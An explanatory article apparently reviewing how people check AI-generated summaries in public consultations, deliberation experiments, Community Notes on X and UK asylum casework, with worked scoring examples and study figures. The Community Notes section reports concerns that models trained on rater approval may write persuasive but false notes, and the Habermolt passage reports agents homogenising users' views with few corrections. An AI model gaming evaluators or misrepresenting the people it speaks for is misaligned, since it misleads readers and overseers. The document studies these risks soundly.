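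| Submission | Vector | Similarity to sentence 1 | Similarity to sentence 2 | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Teach AI in every school." | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| B: "Give workers free AI courses." | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C: "Teach pupils where AI goes wrong." | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| D: "Spend the money on teachers instead." | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

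The average score is 0.804 and the standard deviation is 0.30, so the threshold is about 0.50 and the audit flags D. For the baseline, any two of the four submissions can stand in for the summary. A and B together give 0.804 again, whereas A and D give 0.94. The average over all six possible pairs is 0.905, so the summary scores about 11% below the baseline. It used both sentences on neighbouring requests and had nothing for D. (In an example this small, the baseline also benefits because half the submissions match themselves perfectly. Among 2,500 submissions, six perfect matches make almost no difference.)

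The real audit covered 2,496 submissions on education and 2,757 on trust, or 5,253 records in total. The April version calls these records respondents, but 2,392 people appear under both topics, so there are 2,861 people. Mahajan had already removed French submissions, near-duplicates, off-topic text and anything shorter than five words. The audit checks whether the government overlooked objectors, but the length filter excludes anyone who wrote only a very short objection, such as "Do not use AI".

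### A headline result that reversed

The April version reported that the official summaries scored 9.1% below the baseline on education and 8.0% below it on trust. This suggests that six randomly chosen submissions would have reflected the public's views better than the government's text did.

However, the comparison was uneven. The random "summary" consisted of six whole submissions, each with up to three answers, while the official one consisted of six sentences averaging about 16 words. A longer text covers more subjects, so more submissions will resemble some part of it.

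The current version of the paper compares the official summaries with random text of exactly the same length. Mahajan reports in the abstract that the official summaries had higher average coverage, but that whether this lead is statistically significant depends on the embedding model used for scoring. The April result, that the summaries did worse than chance, no longer stands. It was probably due mainly to a difference in length.

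The April version also reported that the summaries "effectively excluded" 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust. Readers can learn very little from these figures, because the threshold was one standard deviation below the average score and so moves with the scores. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of values fall below that point. If officials had improved the summary so that everyone's score rose by 0.2, the threshold would also have risen by 0.2, and the audit would have flagged the same people. The share also depends heavily on the cut-off. On education, it is 31.8% at half a standard deviation below the average and 1.6% at two.

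### Whose submissions scored lowest

The threshold largely determines how many people the audit flags, but not which people. Mahajan sorted the submissions into groups with similar vectors, nine for education and seven for trust. If low scores had nothing to do with opinion, roughly 16% of each group would fall below the threshold. In the April version, 78.6% of a group critical of educational technology and 88.1% of a group that distrusted oversight of AI fell below it, compared with almost none of the groups closest to official policy.

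The current version still reports low coverage mainly among critics of educational technology and people who distrust technology and its oversight. Several other groups had few or no submissions below the threshold. The April analysis also used three embedding models, and the same groups had the lowest coverage with all three.

The wording of the summaries makes the result believable. The trust summary mentions sceptics but describes them as demanding strict regulation. According to Mahajan, the worst-covered groups include people who reject AI entirely, which is different from wanting it regulated, and people who dispute the assumptions behind the consultation. Similarly, the education summary says respondents emphasise critical thinking and ethics "over narrow technical training", but the submissions closest to that sentence wanted critical thinking and the humanities to replace AI training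 altogether. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, compared the submissions with the summary in the education example. Its repeated runs on the trust summary disagreed too often for Mahajan to rely on them, so the education example is better treated as a lead to check than as a measurement.

The current version tests whether 89 words could have covered the submissions better. It chooses extracts from some of the submissions, with the same total length as the official summary, and scores them on submissions not used in the selection. The extracts had higher coverage both on average and among the worst-covered submissions, so the length limit doesn't explain the whole gap in coverage. However, the extracts were selected for coverage, and they used the participants' own words, which an embedding model may well match more easily than official prose. A string of quotations may also not be readable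 enough to serve as an official summary.

In April, Mahajan made the stronger claim that the gap is a structural property of summarisation by language models. The audit can't establish this, because ISED mixed the models' text with its own drafting, so an omission could have come from either, and because the audit included no summary written entirely by people. People might have produced a similar gap. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) describes research in which the reference summaries used as the standard of comparison also underrepresented some of the views in their sources.

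Another argument from April fails for a simpler reason, which is that the summary is only about 100 words long. Mahajan extracted 2,272 key phrases from the education submissions, found that only 13.2% of them matched the summary, and judged the pattern "inconsistent with good-faith compression". Even an honest author could not fit 2,272 phrases into a summary of that length.

### A list of submissions to reread

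The ranking of submissions is more useful to a reviewer than any of the averages. The April threshold flags about 420 submissions per topic. At one minute each, an official could read them in seven hours, looking for shared objections that the summary omits. A random sample can miss a rare view altogether and will mostly contain views the summary already covers, whereas the ranked list starts with the submissions least like anything in the summary.

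Mahajan built an open-source tool for the purpose, the Co-creation Provenance Lab. An official uploads the responses and a draft summary, sees which submissions have low scores, edits the draft and runs the scores again. The tool can also generate pages on which participants look up their own submissions. The April paper describes these functions but reports no trial in which officials used the tool, so its effect on real summaries is unknown. The MIT Media Lab has a similar project, *VoiceTrace*, for people who want to know whether their comments reached a decision.

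The list of flagged submissions depends a good deal on the embedding model. Mahajan's main model and the two alternatives agreed on whether to flag a submission in 86.1% to 91.1% of cases. These rates overstate how closely the lists match, because most submissions are easy cases that no model flags. If each model flags 16% of submissions, 86.1% agreement means that only 57% of one model's list also appears on the other's, and 91.1% agreement means that 72% does. Because the lowest-scoring groups were stable but the individual submissions were not, a reviewer would do better to read a batch from each of those groups than to work down a single ranking.

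Writing style affects the scores too. The shortest fifth of submissions scored about 0.04 lower than the rest, after adjustment for other features of the text. Among the 2,392 people who wrote on both topics, the audit flagged 154 on both, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Mahajan worries that AI summaries may miss some citizens whatever the subject. Another possible explanation is that the embedding model has more trouble matching terse or unusual text with anything, in which case the summary could already include these people's views. Someone would have to read the submissions to find out which explanation is right.

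Mahajan accepts that a low score is a reason to investigate and does not prove exclusion. For example, someone might write that AI will destroy the teaching profession, and the summary might refer to "concerns about job displacement". The wording is very different, but the summary has arguably included the point.

High scores are the more serious problem, because nobody rereads those submissions. "AI belongs in every classroom" and "AI belongs in no classroom" share a subject and almost all their words, so an embedding model may well place them close together. The score also depends only on the best-matching sentence. The shopkeeper's conditional support for the bus lane would probably score well against "Respondents support the bus lane", which drops the condition. The audit can find people whose submissions resemble no sentence in the summary, but it will often miss a lost condition or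 a reversed opinion.

The audit also can't determine how much space critics should get, and an official may have good reasons to leave a point out of an 89-word summary. The list at least lets the official read the submissions before making that choice. Raising the scores shouldn't become the aim, because a sentence that used the critics' vocabulary would raise them even if it misstated the critics' position. The critics would notice the error, so it makes sense to ask participants directly whether a summary represents them.

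## Participants as reviewers of group statements written by a model

People whose views a text summarises have an advantage as reviewers because each of them already knows part of the source. The person who wrote a response can tell at once whether a summary leaves out its main point, while an official has to read the response first. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure built around this kind of review. A system developed at Google DeepMind drafts statements for a small group that disagrees about a political question, and the members rank the drafts, criticise the top-ranked one and choose a final version.

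The researchers named their model the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), Habermas told a German newspaper that the researchers had misunderstood his theory.

### What members see at each step

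Groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round works as follows:

1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average opinion is 65 words long. Members do not see what the others write.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements. Members do not see this list.
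3. A second, smaller model, called a reward model, predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the 16 candidates. Members do not see the predictions either.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system discards the other 15 candidates, then repeats the process to produce further winners.
5. Members see only these winners. They rate and rank them, and the same voting rule, now applied to real rankings, picks one.
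6. Members criticise that statement in private. The models use the criticisms to produce revised statements by the same hidden process, and members rate and rank those too.
7. Members choose between the winning first statement and the winning revision.

The voting rule, known as the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs by counting how many members rank one above the other. A language model tends to write several nearly identical drafts, which can split the vote if only first choices count. Suppose three of the five members prefer any of three similar drafts to a fourth, but each has a different favourite, while the other two members prefer the fourth. Counting only first choices, the fourth draft would win with two votes to one for each of the others. In pairwise comparisons, each of the three similar drafts beats it by three to two, so one of them wins.

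Members act as reviewers, since no statement becomes the group's until they have ranked it. They also write down their opinions before they see any of the model's text, which gives them some of the independence of blind review. If a statement omits a point that one of the five members made, that member can notice. But members can't check claims about the rest of the group, because they haven't seen each other's opinions. For example, no member could confirm the claim that "most of us would accept a trial period".

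Members do not see the reward model's predictions of their preferences. If the prediction for one member is wrong, the group may never see a draft that this member would have liked. In the essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and several co-authors warn that the predictions could be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. They suggest letting members see and correct the predictions.

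### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement, but they were not professionals. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. This comparison had no criticism stage, so participants judged only first drafts.

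The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105. Length affected people's ratings, but members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for it. A separate panel of 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but there was no significant difference in their ratings of whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the machine's statements were more faithful to the group's opinions.

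The evidence for the criticism stage is stronger. In three further experiments with 1,692 people in 349 groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether people favoured a revision simply because they had worked for it, the researchers ran another test with 245 people, in which everyone wrote criticisms but the model used them for only some of the new statements. Members ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher, which means the criticisms improved the text and did not just make people feel consulted.

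The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and the results were similar. The assembly had no expert testimony. The essay leaves open whether people would take part in good faith if a real political decision depended on the outcome.

All these figures describe an old system, built on the 2022 language model Chinchilla, and the data are from 2023. A current model would very likely write better drafts, but members still couldn't check claims about opinions they hadn't seen.

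### Minority views

Tessler and colleagues measured how much weight each statement gave to the minority in its group. They used an embedding model to place every opinion and statement on a line between "No, I disagree" and "Yes, I agree". In simplified form, the minority's weight *w* is the number that solves:

statement's position = (1 − *w*) × majority's position + *w* × minority's position

The researchers found that the first statements gave the minority an average weight of about 0.29, and the revised statements about 0.36. For example, if "no" is 0, "yes" is 1, the majority averages 0.9 and the minority 0.2, these weights would put the first statement at 0.70 and the revised one at 0.65. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, so the first statements represented them in proportion and the revisions gave them extra weight, probably because members of the minority had more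 to object to in the first statement.

The measure is rough. An opinion's place on the line explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly its writer said they agreed or disagreed. It also measures only how far a statement leans towards yes or no, not whether it includes anyone's reasons, so a statement could move towards the minority by sounding less certain while omitting the minority's main argument.

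Group members' views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, although the revised text leaned towards the minority. When a group disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. In two-thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did.

This may be a success for a deliberation, but it is awkward for a review because the reviewers' standard has moved towards the text they are reviewing. Anchoring could explain some of the movement. The researchers found that seeing more statements on the majority's side didn't make people more likely to move that way, and that 372 people who only read one another's opinions did not converge. These results rule out some simple explanations, but they don't show how much of the movement came from the arguments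 and how much from the appeal of a well-written compromise.

### Agreeing with a statement and checking it

In the experiments, members rated how far they agreed with a statement and how good its argument was. These ratings don't measure whether the statement reports the group's opinions correctly. If four members want to lower the voting age and one does not, all five might endorse "We believe young people deserve a voice in politics", even though it hides the disagreement. The fifth member might also reject "Most of us want to lower the voting age", even though it is accurate.

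*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) argues that it is not enough for participants to endorse a text, and that they must be able to trace and contest how it represents them. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) adds that AI summaries tend to make people sound more united than they are, and argues that participants should see how the system categorised their input. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) objects that the Habermas Machine gives humans a secondary role. This seems a fair description of the last step, where members choose between two texts that the model wrote, without being able to edit either.

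Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view. People may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement, and the essay gives the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". That would be a better statement, but members would still need a way to check that it describes the disagreement correctly. The criticism stage is a more convincing answer, because members can point out omissions and the model does act on criticism.

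In a group of five, a fuller check would take little time, because the other four opinions come to about 260 words, roughly a minute of reading. Members could see these opinions, without names, beside the final statement and say whether it reports them correctly, separately from whether they agree with it. But people may write less frankly if they know the others will read their words.

Zaghouani proposes a more elaborate version for large groups. Software would link each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it, and would test a link by deleting a contribution, regenerating the clause and seeing whether it changed. Participants could normally challenge up to three clauses per round. Zaghouani gives no test results for this design and estimates that with 50,000 participants, the human facilitators' review alone would take more than 24 hours.

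### Why the method is hard to scale

Every participant has to write, read, rank and criticise. If each of the 50,114 responses to the British water review had required 15 minutes of this work, the total would have been about 12,500 hours, compared with the 22 hours that experts spent on spot checks. The public would supply most of this time, so the department might not mind. But respondents would have to stay involved to review the drafts after submitting their views, and many people who fill in a consultation form want nothing more to do with it.

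Each person's review also achieves less as the group grows. A 126-word statement has about 25 words per member in a group of five, but about an eighth of a word in a group of 1,000. Most members of the larger group will find their particular point missing, and each member's criticism is one of 1,000. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* acknowledges that seeking endorsement from a large group could produce bland statements, and that it is already hard to tell whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions includes invented ones.

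The essay's main proposal is to combine opinions in layers. A thousand people would form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The system would combine the statements of ten tables at a time, then combine those ten results into one. People could inspect the text at every layer, which would make each step easier to check than condensing 1,000 opinions into one page at once.

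Layers could disadvantage small minorities, however. If 5% of the 1,000 hold a view and sit at random, about 91 of the 100 tables will have one supporter or none. The view then has to survive as a lone objection at the first layer and again at the next two. Seating people with similar views together would help, but opponents would then talk to each other less.

### Agents that take part for people

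Another response to the shortage of time is to have software participate on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which an AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and then writes opinions and ranks statements for them. The Schulze method again determines the winning statement. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows each user the agent's action that a model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

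This moves participants from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they can step in but don't have to approve each opinion, and few stepped in. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. Other evidence makes it doubtful that the revision rate was low because the agents were accurate. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic, with average cosine similarities of 0.745 and 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes alone began with the same phrase. The comparison is weak because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that the model's tendencies were replacing the users' views and that hardly anyone noticed.

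### DeliberationBank and its stand-in judge

Researchers can also predict what participants would think of a summary instead of asking them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes DeliberationBank, a dataset for this purpose. The researchers collected opinions from 3,000 people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs, tipping and vaccination. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions. Then 4,500 other people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it.

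None of these judges had contributed to the summary they rated. Outside raters can be useful, as they are for notes on the platform X, but they can't confirm that a summary represents its sources. If a judge holds a view that nobody in the sample expressed, an accurate summary will leave that view out, and the judge will give the summary a low rating.

The researchers used 3,600 of the judgements to train a small language model, DeliberationJudge, and kept 900 to test it. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts that person's four ratings in about 0.03 seconds. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.48 with the real ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The best general-purpose model reached about 0.20.

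This is a clear improvement, but the predictions are still not accurate enough to replace an individual's own ratings. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings of how well a summary reflects someone's perspective was 0.50, so the predictions explain about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. Some of the rest may be impossible to predict, since two people with the same opinion can rate the same summary differently. The dataset can't show how often this happens, because only one person made each judgement.

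Averages over many people should be more reliable, and the researchers use them to rank language models. When they compared the judge's ranking of the five original models with the human ranking, the rank correlation was 0.60 for how well summaries reflected people's perspectives. With only five models, a random ordering would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in six.

DeliberationJudge then rated summaries by 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Overall scores ranged from 0.550 to 0.622. One point on the original five-point rating equals 0.125 on this scale, so the best and worst models were little more than half a point apart.

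### The gap for minority opinions

To study minority views, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. For every model, predicted representativeness was lower for those who said yes. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs, or about two-thirds of a rating point, and was about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives.

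A second method used embeddings to find opinions unlike the others on the same side or topic. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored about 0.036 lower, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by 0.001. The two methods picked out almost entirely different people. Many people who felt they were in a minority had written fairly common opinions, often in uncertain language, and people with unusual arguments often did not realise their arguments were unusual.

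A gap of this kind can appear even when a summary is fair. A summary that gives 10% of its space to a view held by 10% of people will still reflect the majority's perspective better than the minority's. The judge may also be less accurate for unusual opinions, since its training data included few of them, and this could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Applying the embedding method to the 4,500 human judges would show whether their judgments have the same gap.

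In the Habermas Machine study, minorities received more than their share of weight, but only after members had criticised the first statement. The DeliberationBank summaries had no such stage, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. The studies also differ in group size and in what they measure, but together they are consistent with the idea that minorities do better when they can respond to a draft.

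### What predicted approval leaves out

The Habermas Machine also predicts approval, but it uses the predictions only to decide which drafts people see, and people can then reject its choice. When DeliberationJudge replaces the people, nobody can correct a wrong prediction or raise an objection that their original opinion didn't mention. Nobody has consented to the result either, because a score of 0.62 only predicts approval.

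The researchers suggest that developers could use the judge to train better summarisers. The predicted score could then rise without the summaries improving, as with the coverage scores in the Canadian audit.

Simulated discussion can go wrong in a similar way. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the initial answers of people in 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, then let the agents discuss it. In two comparisons designed to treat people and agents alike, the agents' rate of full consensus was 34 to 44 percentage points higher than the people's. About a fifth of the human participants never posted, whereas the agents almost always did. The size of the gap may be different for political questions, which often have no right answer, unlike a logic puzzle. But simulated groups used to forecast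 whether the public will accept a statement are likely to agree too easily.

A random sample of 400 people is enough to estimate, within about five percentage points, what share of 50,000 respondents think a summary misrepresents them. Predictions would be more useful for deciding which participants to ask. The organisers could then send the same draft to the respondents with the lowest predicted scores, as an official could start with the lowest-scoring submissions in the Canadian audit.

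## Volunteer raters and AI-written notes on X

Community Notes lets users of the social media platform X attach short, sourced corrections to posts they consider misleading. A volunteer writes a note, other volunteers rate it, and X displays it under the post only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. The programme began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar features. Since September 2025, automated writers have also been able to propose notes, but only people can rate them.

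Volunteers on X choose which notes to rate, whereas officials in Scotland had to go through every label. Human review is still required, because a note that nobody rates never appears.

### Who writes and who rates

Before the first AI writer started, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argued in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* for letting AI draft notes while people rate them. Several of them worked on Community Notes at X. They argued that people trust a note because of who evaluated it, regardless of who drafted it. In their view, AI writers could cover far more posts, but if AI also rated the notes, the programme could become another form of the top-down fact-checking that many people distrust.

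They also worried that a model trained to win raters' approval might learn to write false notes that are persuasive, seem neutral and cite evidence that looks solid. Another of their concerns was that automated writers could propose more notes than volunteers have time to rate.

X adopted the proposed division of work between AI writers and human raters. Analytics India Magazine reported at the launch that AI writers cannot rate other people's notes, and X promises in its guide, quoted in BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*, that "humans still decide what's helpful enough to show". Outside developers can run their own AI writers. X limits a note to 280 characters and requires a link to a source. A new AI writer must pass automatic checks on 50 notes before raters see any of its work, and X then limits how many notes it can submit based on its record.

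Raters know when a note comes from AI because X labels it in purple text on the rating form (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). None of the studies below hid the label from some of the raters, so they can't show whether the label makes raters stricter or more lenient.

Miller and colleagues both run Community Notes and built its largest AI writer, the Community Writer. One model picks posts where a note is likely to succeed, two versions of X's Grok model research and draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. After a note is submitted, another model checks its ratings every minute and can delete it after as few as three ratings. People decide which notes X shows, but these models filter much of what people can rate. One of the Grok versions was also trained on what raters had previously found helpful,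 a kind of training that Li and colleagues thought could produce persuasive errors.

In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes, in which Grok writes a draft and contributors improve it through ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes this procedure, which resembles the criticism stage of the Habermas Machine.

### The scoring rule

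A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. A statistical model predicts every rating from four parts:

predicted rating = general average + rater's term + note's term + (rater's position × note's position)

The rater's term is high for people who rate most notes generously. The positions lie on an axis of disagreement that the model learns from who tends to agree with whom, without anyone stating their politics. In practice, negative positions correspond to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product is positive, so the model predicts a higher rating regardless of the note's quality. The note's own term measures the approval that remains after accounting for viewpoint.

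Suppose ten people rate two notes. Eight are at position +1 and two are at −1, and the general average plus the rater's term is 0.3 for everyone.

| | "Helpful" from the eight at +1 | "Helpful" from the two at −1 | Overall approval | Note's term | Note's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 | 0 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 6 | 2 | 80% | 0.575 | −0.125 |

Note A's average rating is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. If *n* is its term and *p* its position, the best fit solves two equations:

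0.3 + *n* + *p* = 1

0.3 + *n* − *p* = 0

Adding them gives *n* = 0.2, so *p* = 0.5. Note B's averages are 0.75 and 1, and the same method gives *n* = 0.575 and *p* = −0.125. A simple vote would treat the two notes alike, but the model attributes most of Note A's support to viewpoint.

According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note can appear only if its term is at least 0.40 and its position is less than 0.5 from zero. Note A fails both tests. A note must also pass further checks, including a minimum ratio of helpful to unhelpful ratings. Once X has shown a note, its term can fall to 0.39 before X withdraws it, and its status becomes permanent two weeks after it was written. Since late 2025, a second model has been able to approve notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them.

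Note B wouldn't pass the main model yet either, because ten ratings are too few. The model pulls every note's term towards zero, and Laprevotte calculates that this works like adding about nine imaginary ratings that give the note no credit:

0.575 × 10 ÷ (10 + 8.97) = 0.30

If further ratings followed the same pattern, Note B would pass at 21 ratings. The adjustment makes it harder for a few friends to push a note through. Oddly, it also means that one more "helpful" from a rater on the note's own side can lower the note's term. This happens because the model pulls note terms towards zero five times as strongly as positions, so it tends to explain support by viewpoint where it can.

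### How AI notes compare with human ones

AI writers took over much of the note writing within a year. In November 2025, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible to the public each day. By May 2026, eight such accounts were writing about half, according to the publication Indicator. In June, the Community Writer alone wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed. People still contribute a good deal, since 30% of the posts with a displayed note had no AI-proposed note.

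Studies disagree about whether X shows AI notes more often than human ones. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, Purnell (2026) found that raters approved 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of AI. About 18% of the human notes argued that a post was not misleading, which the AI accounts never did, and X doesn't display such notes. Leaving them out raises the human figure to at most 10.9%. AI writers also choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post.

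In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. X showed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human notes. The AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many would have passed was not significant.

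Individual ratings also favoured the AI notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, their advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. AI notes therefore seem to do at least as well as human notes when they get the same exposure.

The reasons that raters tick suggest that AI notes improve on human ones more in tone and sourcing than in accuracy. On posts with both kinds of note, raters who liked a note credited AI notes with good sources more often than human ones (58.2% against 51.2%), and raters who disliked a note called AI notes argumentative or biased less often (15.4% against 22.3%). But those who disliked a note were about as likely to call it incorrect whether it was written by AI (24.0%) or a human (22.6%), and Purnell also found almost no difference. This pattern would be expected if models were learning to please raters, but it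 doesn't show that AI notes contain persuasive errors. None of these studies used notes with deliberately planted errors, so how often raters catch errors is unknown.

Raters can catch AI writers adding notes to posts that don't need them. In Li and Bakker's comparison, raters called the note unnecessary in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes and 25.7% of critical ratings of human notes, often because the writer had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. A volunteer can see this in seconds, without opening a source. But a mistaken note can still spread without raters' approval. Raters never approved a mistaken AI note about a video of a "No Kings" protest, but it spread in screenshots, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

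### Most notes never get a decision

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), since updated with data to June 2026, reports that only 9.4% of the notes written since January 2024 have been rated helpful. Volunteers rejected 3.5%, and the other 87.1% remain undecided.

Many undecided notes have too few ratings. A note effectively needs about ten to appear, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer. Of the 529,847 undecided notes that passed every other test of the main model, Laprevotte found that about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Waiting longer would rarely have helped, since 44% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69% received none after the third day.

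Even with more raters, however, X would not show most of the backlog. Purnell counted 7,040 AI notes that too few people had rated and estimated that X would have shown 6,193 of them with enough ratings. This assumes that raters would approve them as often as the notes that received a verdict, 88.8% of which were approved. But that rate excludes notes that the algorithm blocked because their support came mainly from one side, about 15,500 by Purnell's own breakdown. Including them, raters approved 5,673 of about 21,850 AI notes that had enough ratings, or 26%. At that rate, X would have shown about 1,800 of the 7,040 notes.

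Notes also arrive late, on average 26 hours after the post. Laprevotte cites studies in which about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened by the time its note appeared. AI has sped up the writing more than the review. When the Community Writer and someone else both propose a note, the Community Writer is first 60% of the time. But in Purnell's data, the median wait from writing to verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, not a significant difference.

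It's hard to tell whether the pool of active raters is growing. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that 605,000 people write or rate at least one note a month, but they give no earlier figure for comparison. The number who have ever taken part rose from 930,000 in December 2024 to 1.28 million a year later and 1.41 million in June 2026. That is about 29,000 newcomers a month in 2025 and 21,000 a month in early 2026. The total includes people who have since left, so the number of active raters could have fallen over the same period.

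About 40,000 people write notes each month. That number has been fairly stable since late 2024, but new writers leave sooner than they used to. Of those who started in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. The decline began before AI writers arrived, so AI writers can't have caused all of it.

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes but received only 22% of ratings, so its notes averaged about 40% as many ratings as everyone else's. Miller and colleagues say this saves volunteers' time, and much of the reduction probably does, because the Community Writer deletes notes that start badly. But it also means that fewer people look at each note and might notice a mistake.

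### A diverse crowd or an expert

The evidence that volunteers approve accurate notes is fairly good. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate, and a review which found that small, diverse groups identify misinformation about as precisely as professional fact-checkers. Professionals can be slow. Laprevotte cites research which found that, during the 2022 US midterm elections, the median institutional fact-check came four days after a false story first appeared.

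Besides ensuring that published notes are accurate, a check should get notes onto the posts that need them. Laprevotte also cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never display any. Volunteer rating can leave a note undecided because too few people rate it, whereas an expert assigned to the note has to make a decision. Some undecided notes are no loss because they concern jokes or posts that hardly anyone saw. But according to another study that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite, volunteers are less likely to rate claims that take effort to research, and these are the claims on which an expert would help most.

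Political claims are harder to settle. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and argue that the rule leaves too much polarising content without a note. A correct note about a disputed election may fail because one side dislikes it. An expert could approve that note, but the people who most need the correction may not believe the expert. Li and colleagues wanted the crowd to solve this problem.

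Raters' judgements are also less independent than they look. As *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains, a contributor's rating score rises when a rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't, and newcomers need a score of 5 before they can write notes. This discourages careless rating, but it also rewards people for guessing what others will think. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that, once viewpoint is accounted for, the model gives every rater equal influence over a note's score, however reliable that rater has been, which slows agreement.

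Volunteer raters seem to be good at keeping out bad notes but poor at approving good ones in time. They also depend on experts, because many notes cite professional fact-checks. The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* saw Community Notes and its AI writers as support for their work, not a replacement.

The COVID-19 study was published in 2024, before AI writers joined, so its 97% accuracy figure may not hold for notes by models that have learned what raters like. Experts could test this by checking a random sample of the AI notes that X has shown, while volunteers would still decide which notes to show.

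## Caseworkers and AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

The Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims in the United Kingdom, gives caseworkers AI summaries of asylum interviews. During a pilot in 2024, specialists read every summary before caseworkers used it. The Home Office gave the tool to all its asylum caseworkers in April 2026, and since then specialists have read only a small sample. Caseworkers can use the remaining summaries without a prior check, and the Home Office relies on the caseworker who decides the claim to check them.

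That caseworker has to judge whether the applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution, using information about the country they fled and an interview that someone else may have conducted. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group commissioned from three barristers, cites a ruling that decision-makers must weigh everything capable of bearing on the claim. A single missing detail can therefore matter a great deal. For example, an applicant might mention on page 38 of the transcript that the police detained her a second time, but the summary might include only the first arrest. A caseworker who later comes across a document about the second arrest may suspect that she invented it.

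### What the two tools produce

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) turns an interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), it is meant to help caseworkers get to know a case or return to one. The pilot version did not include references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep it technically simple.

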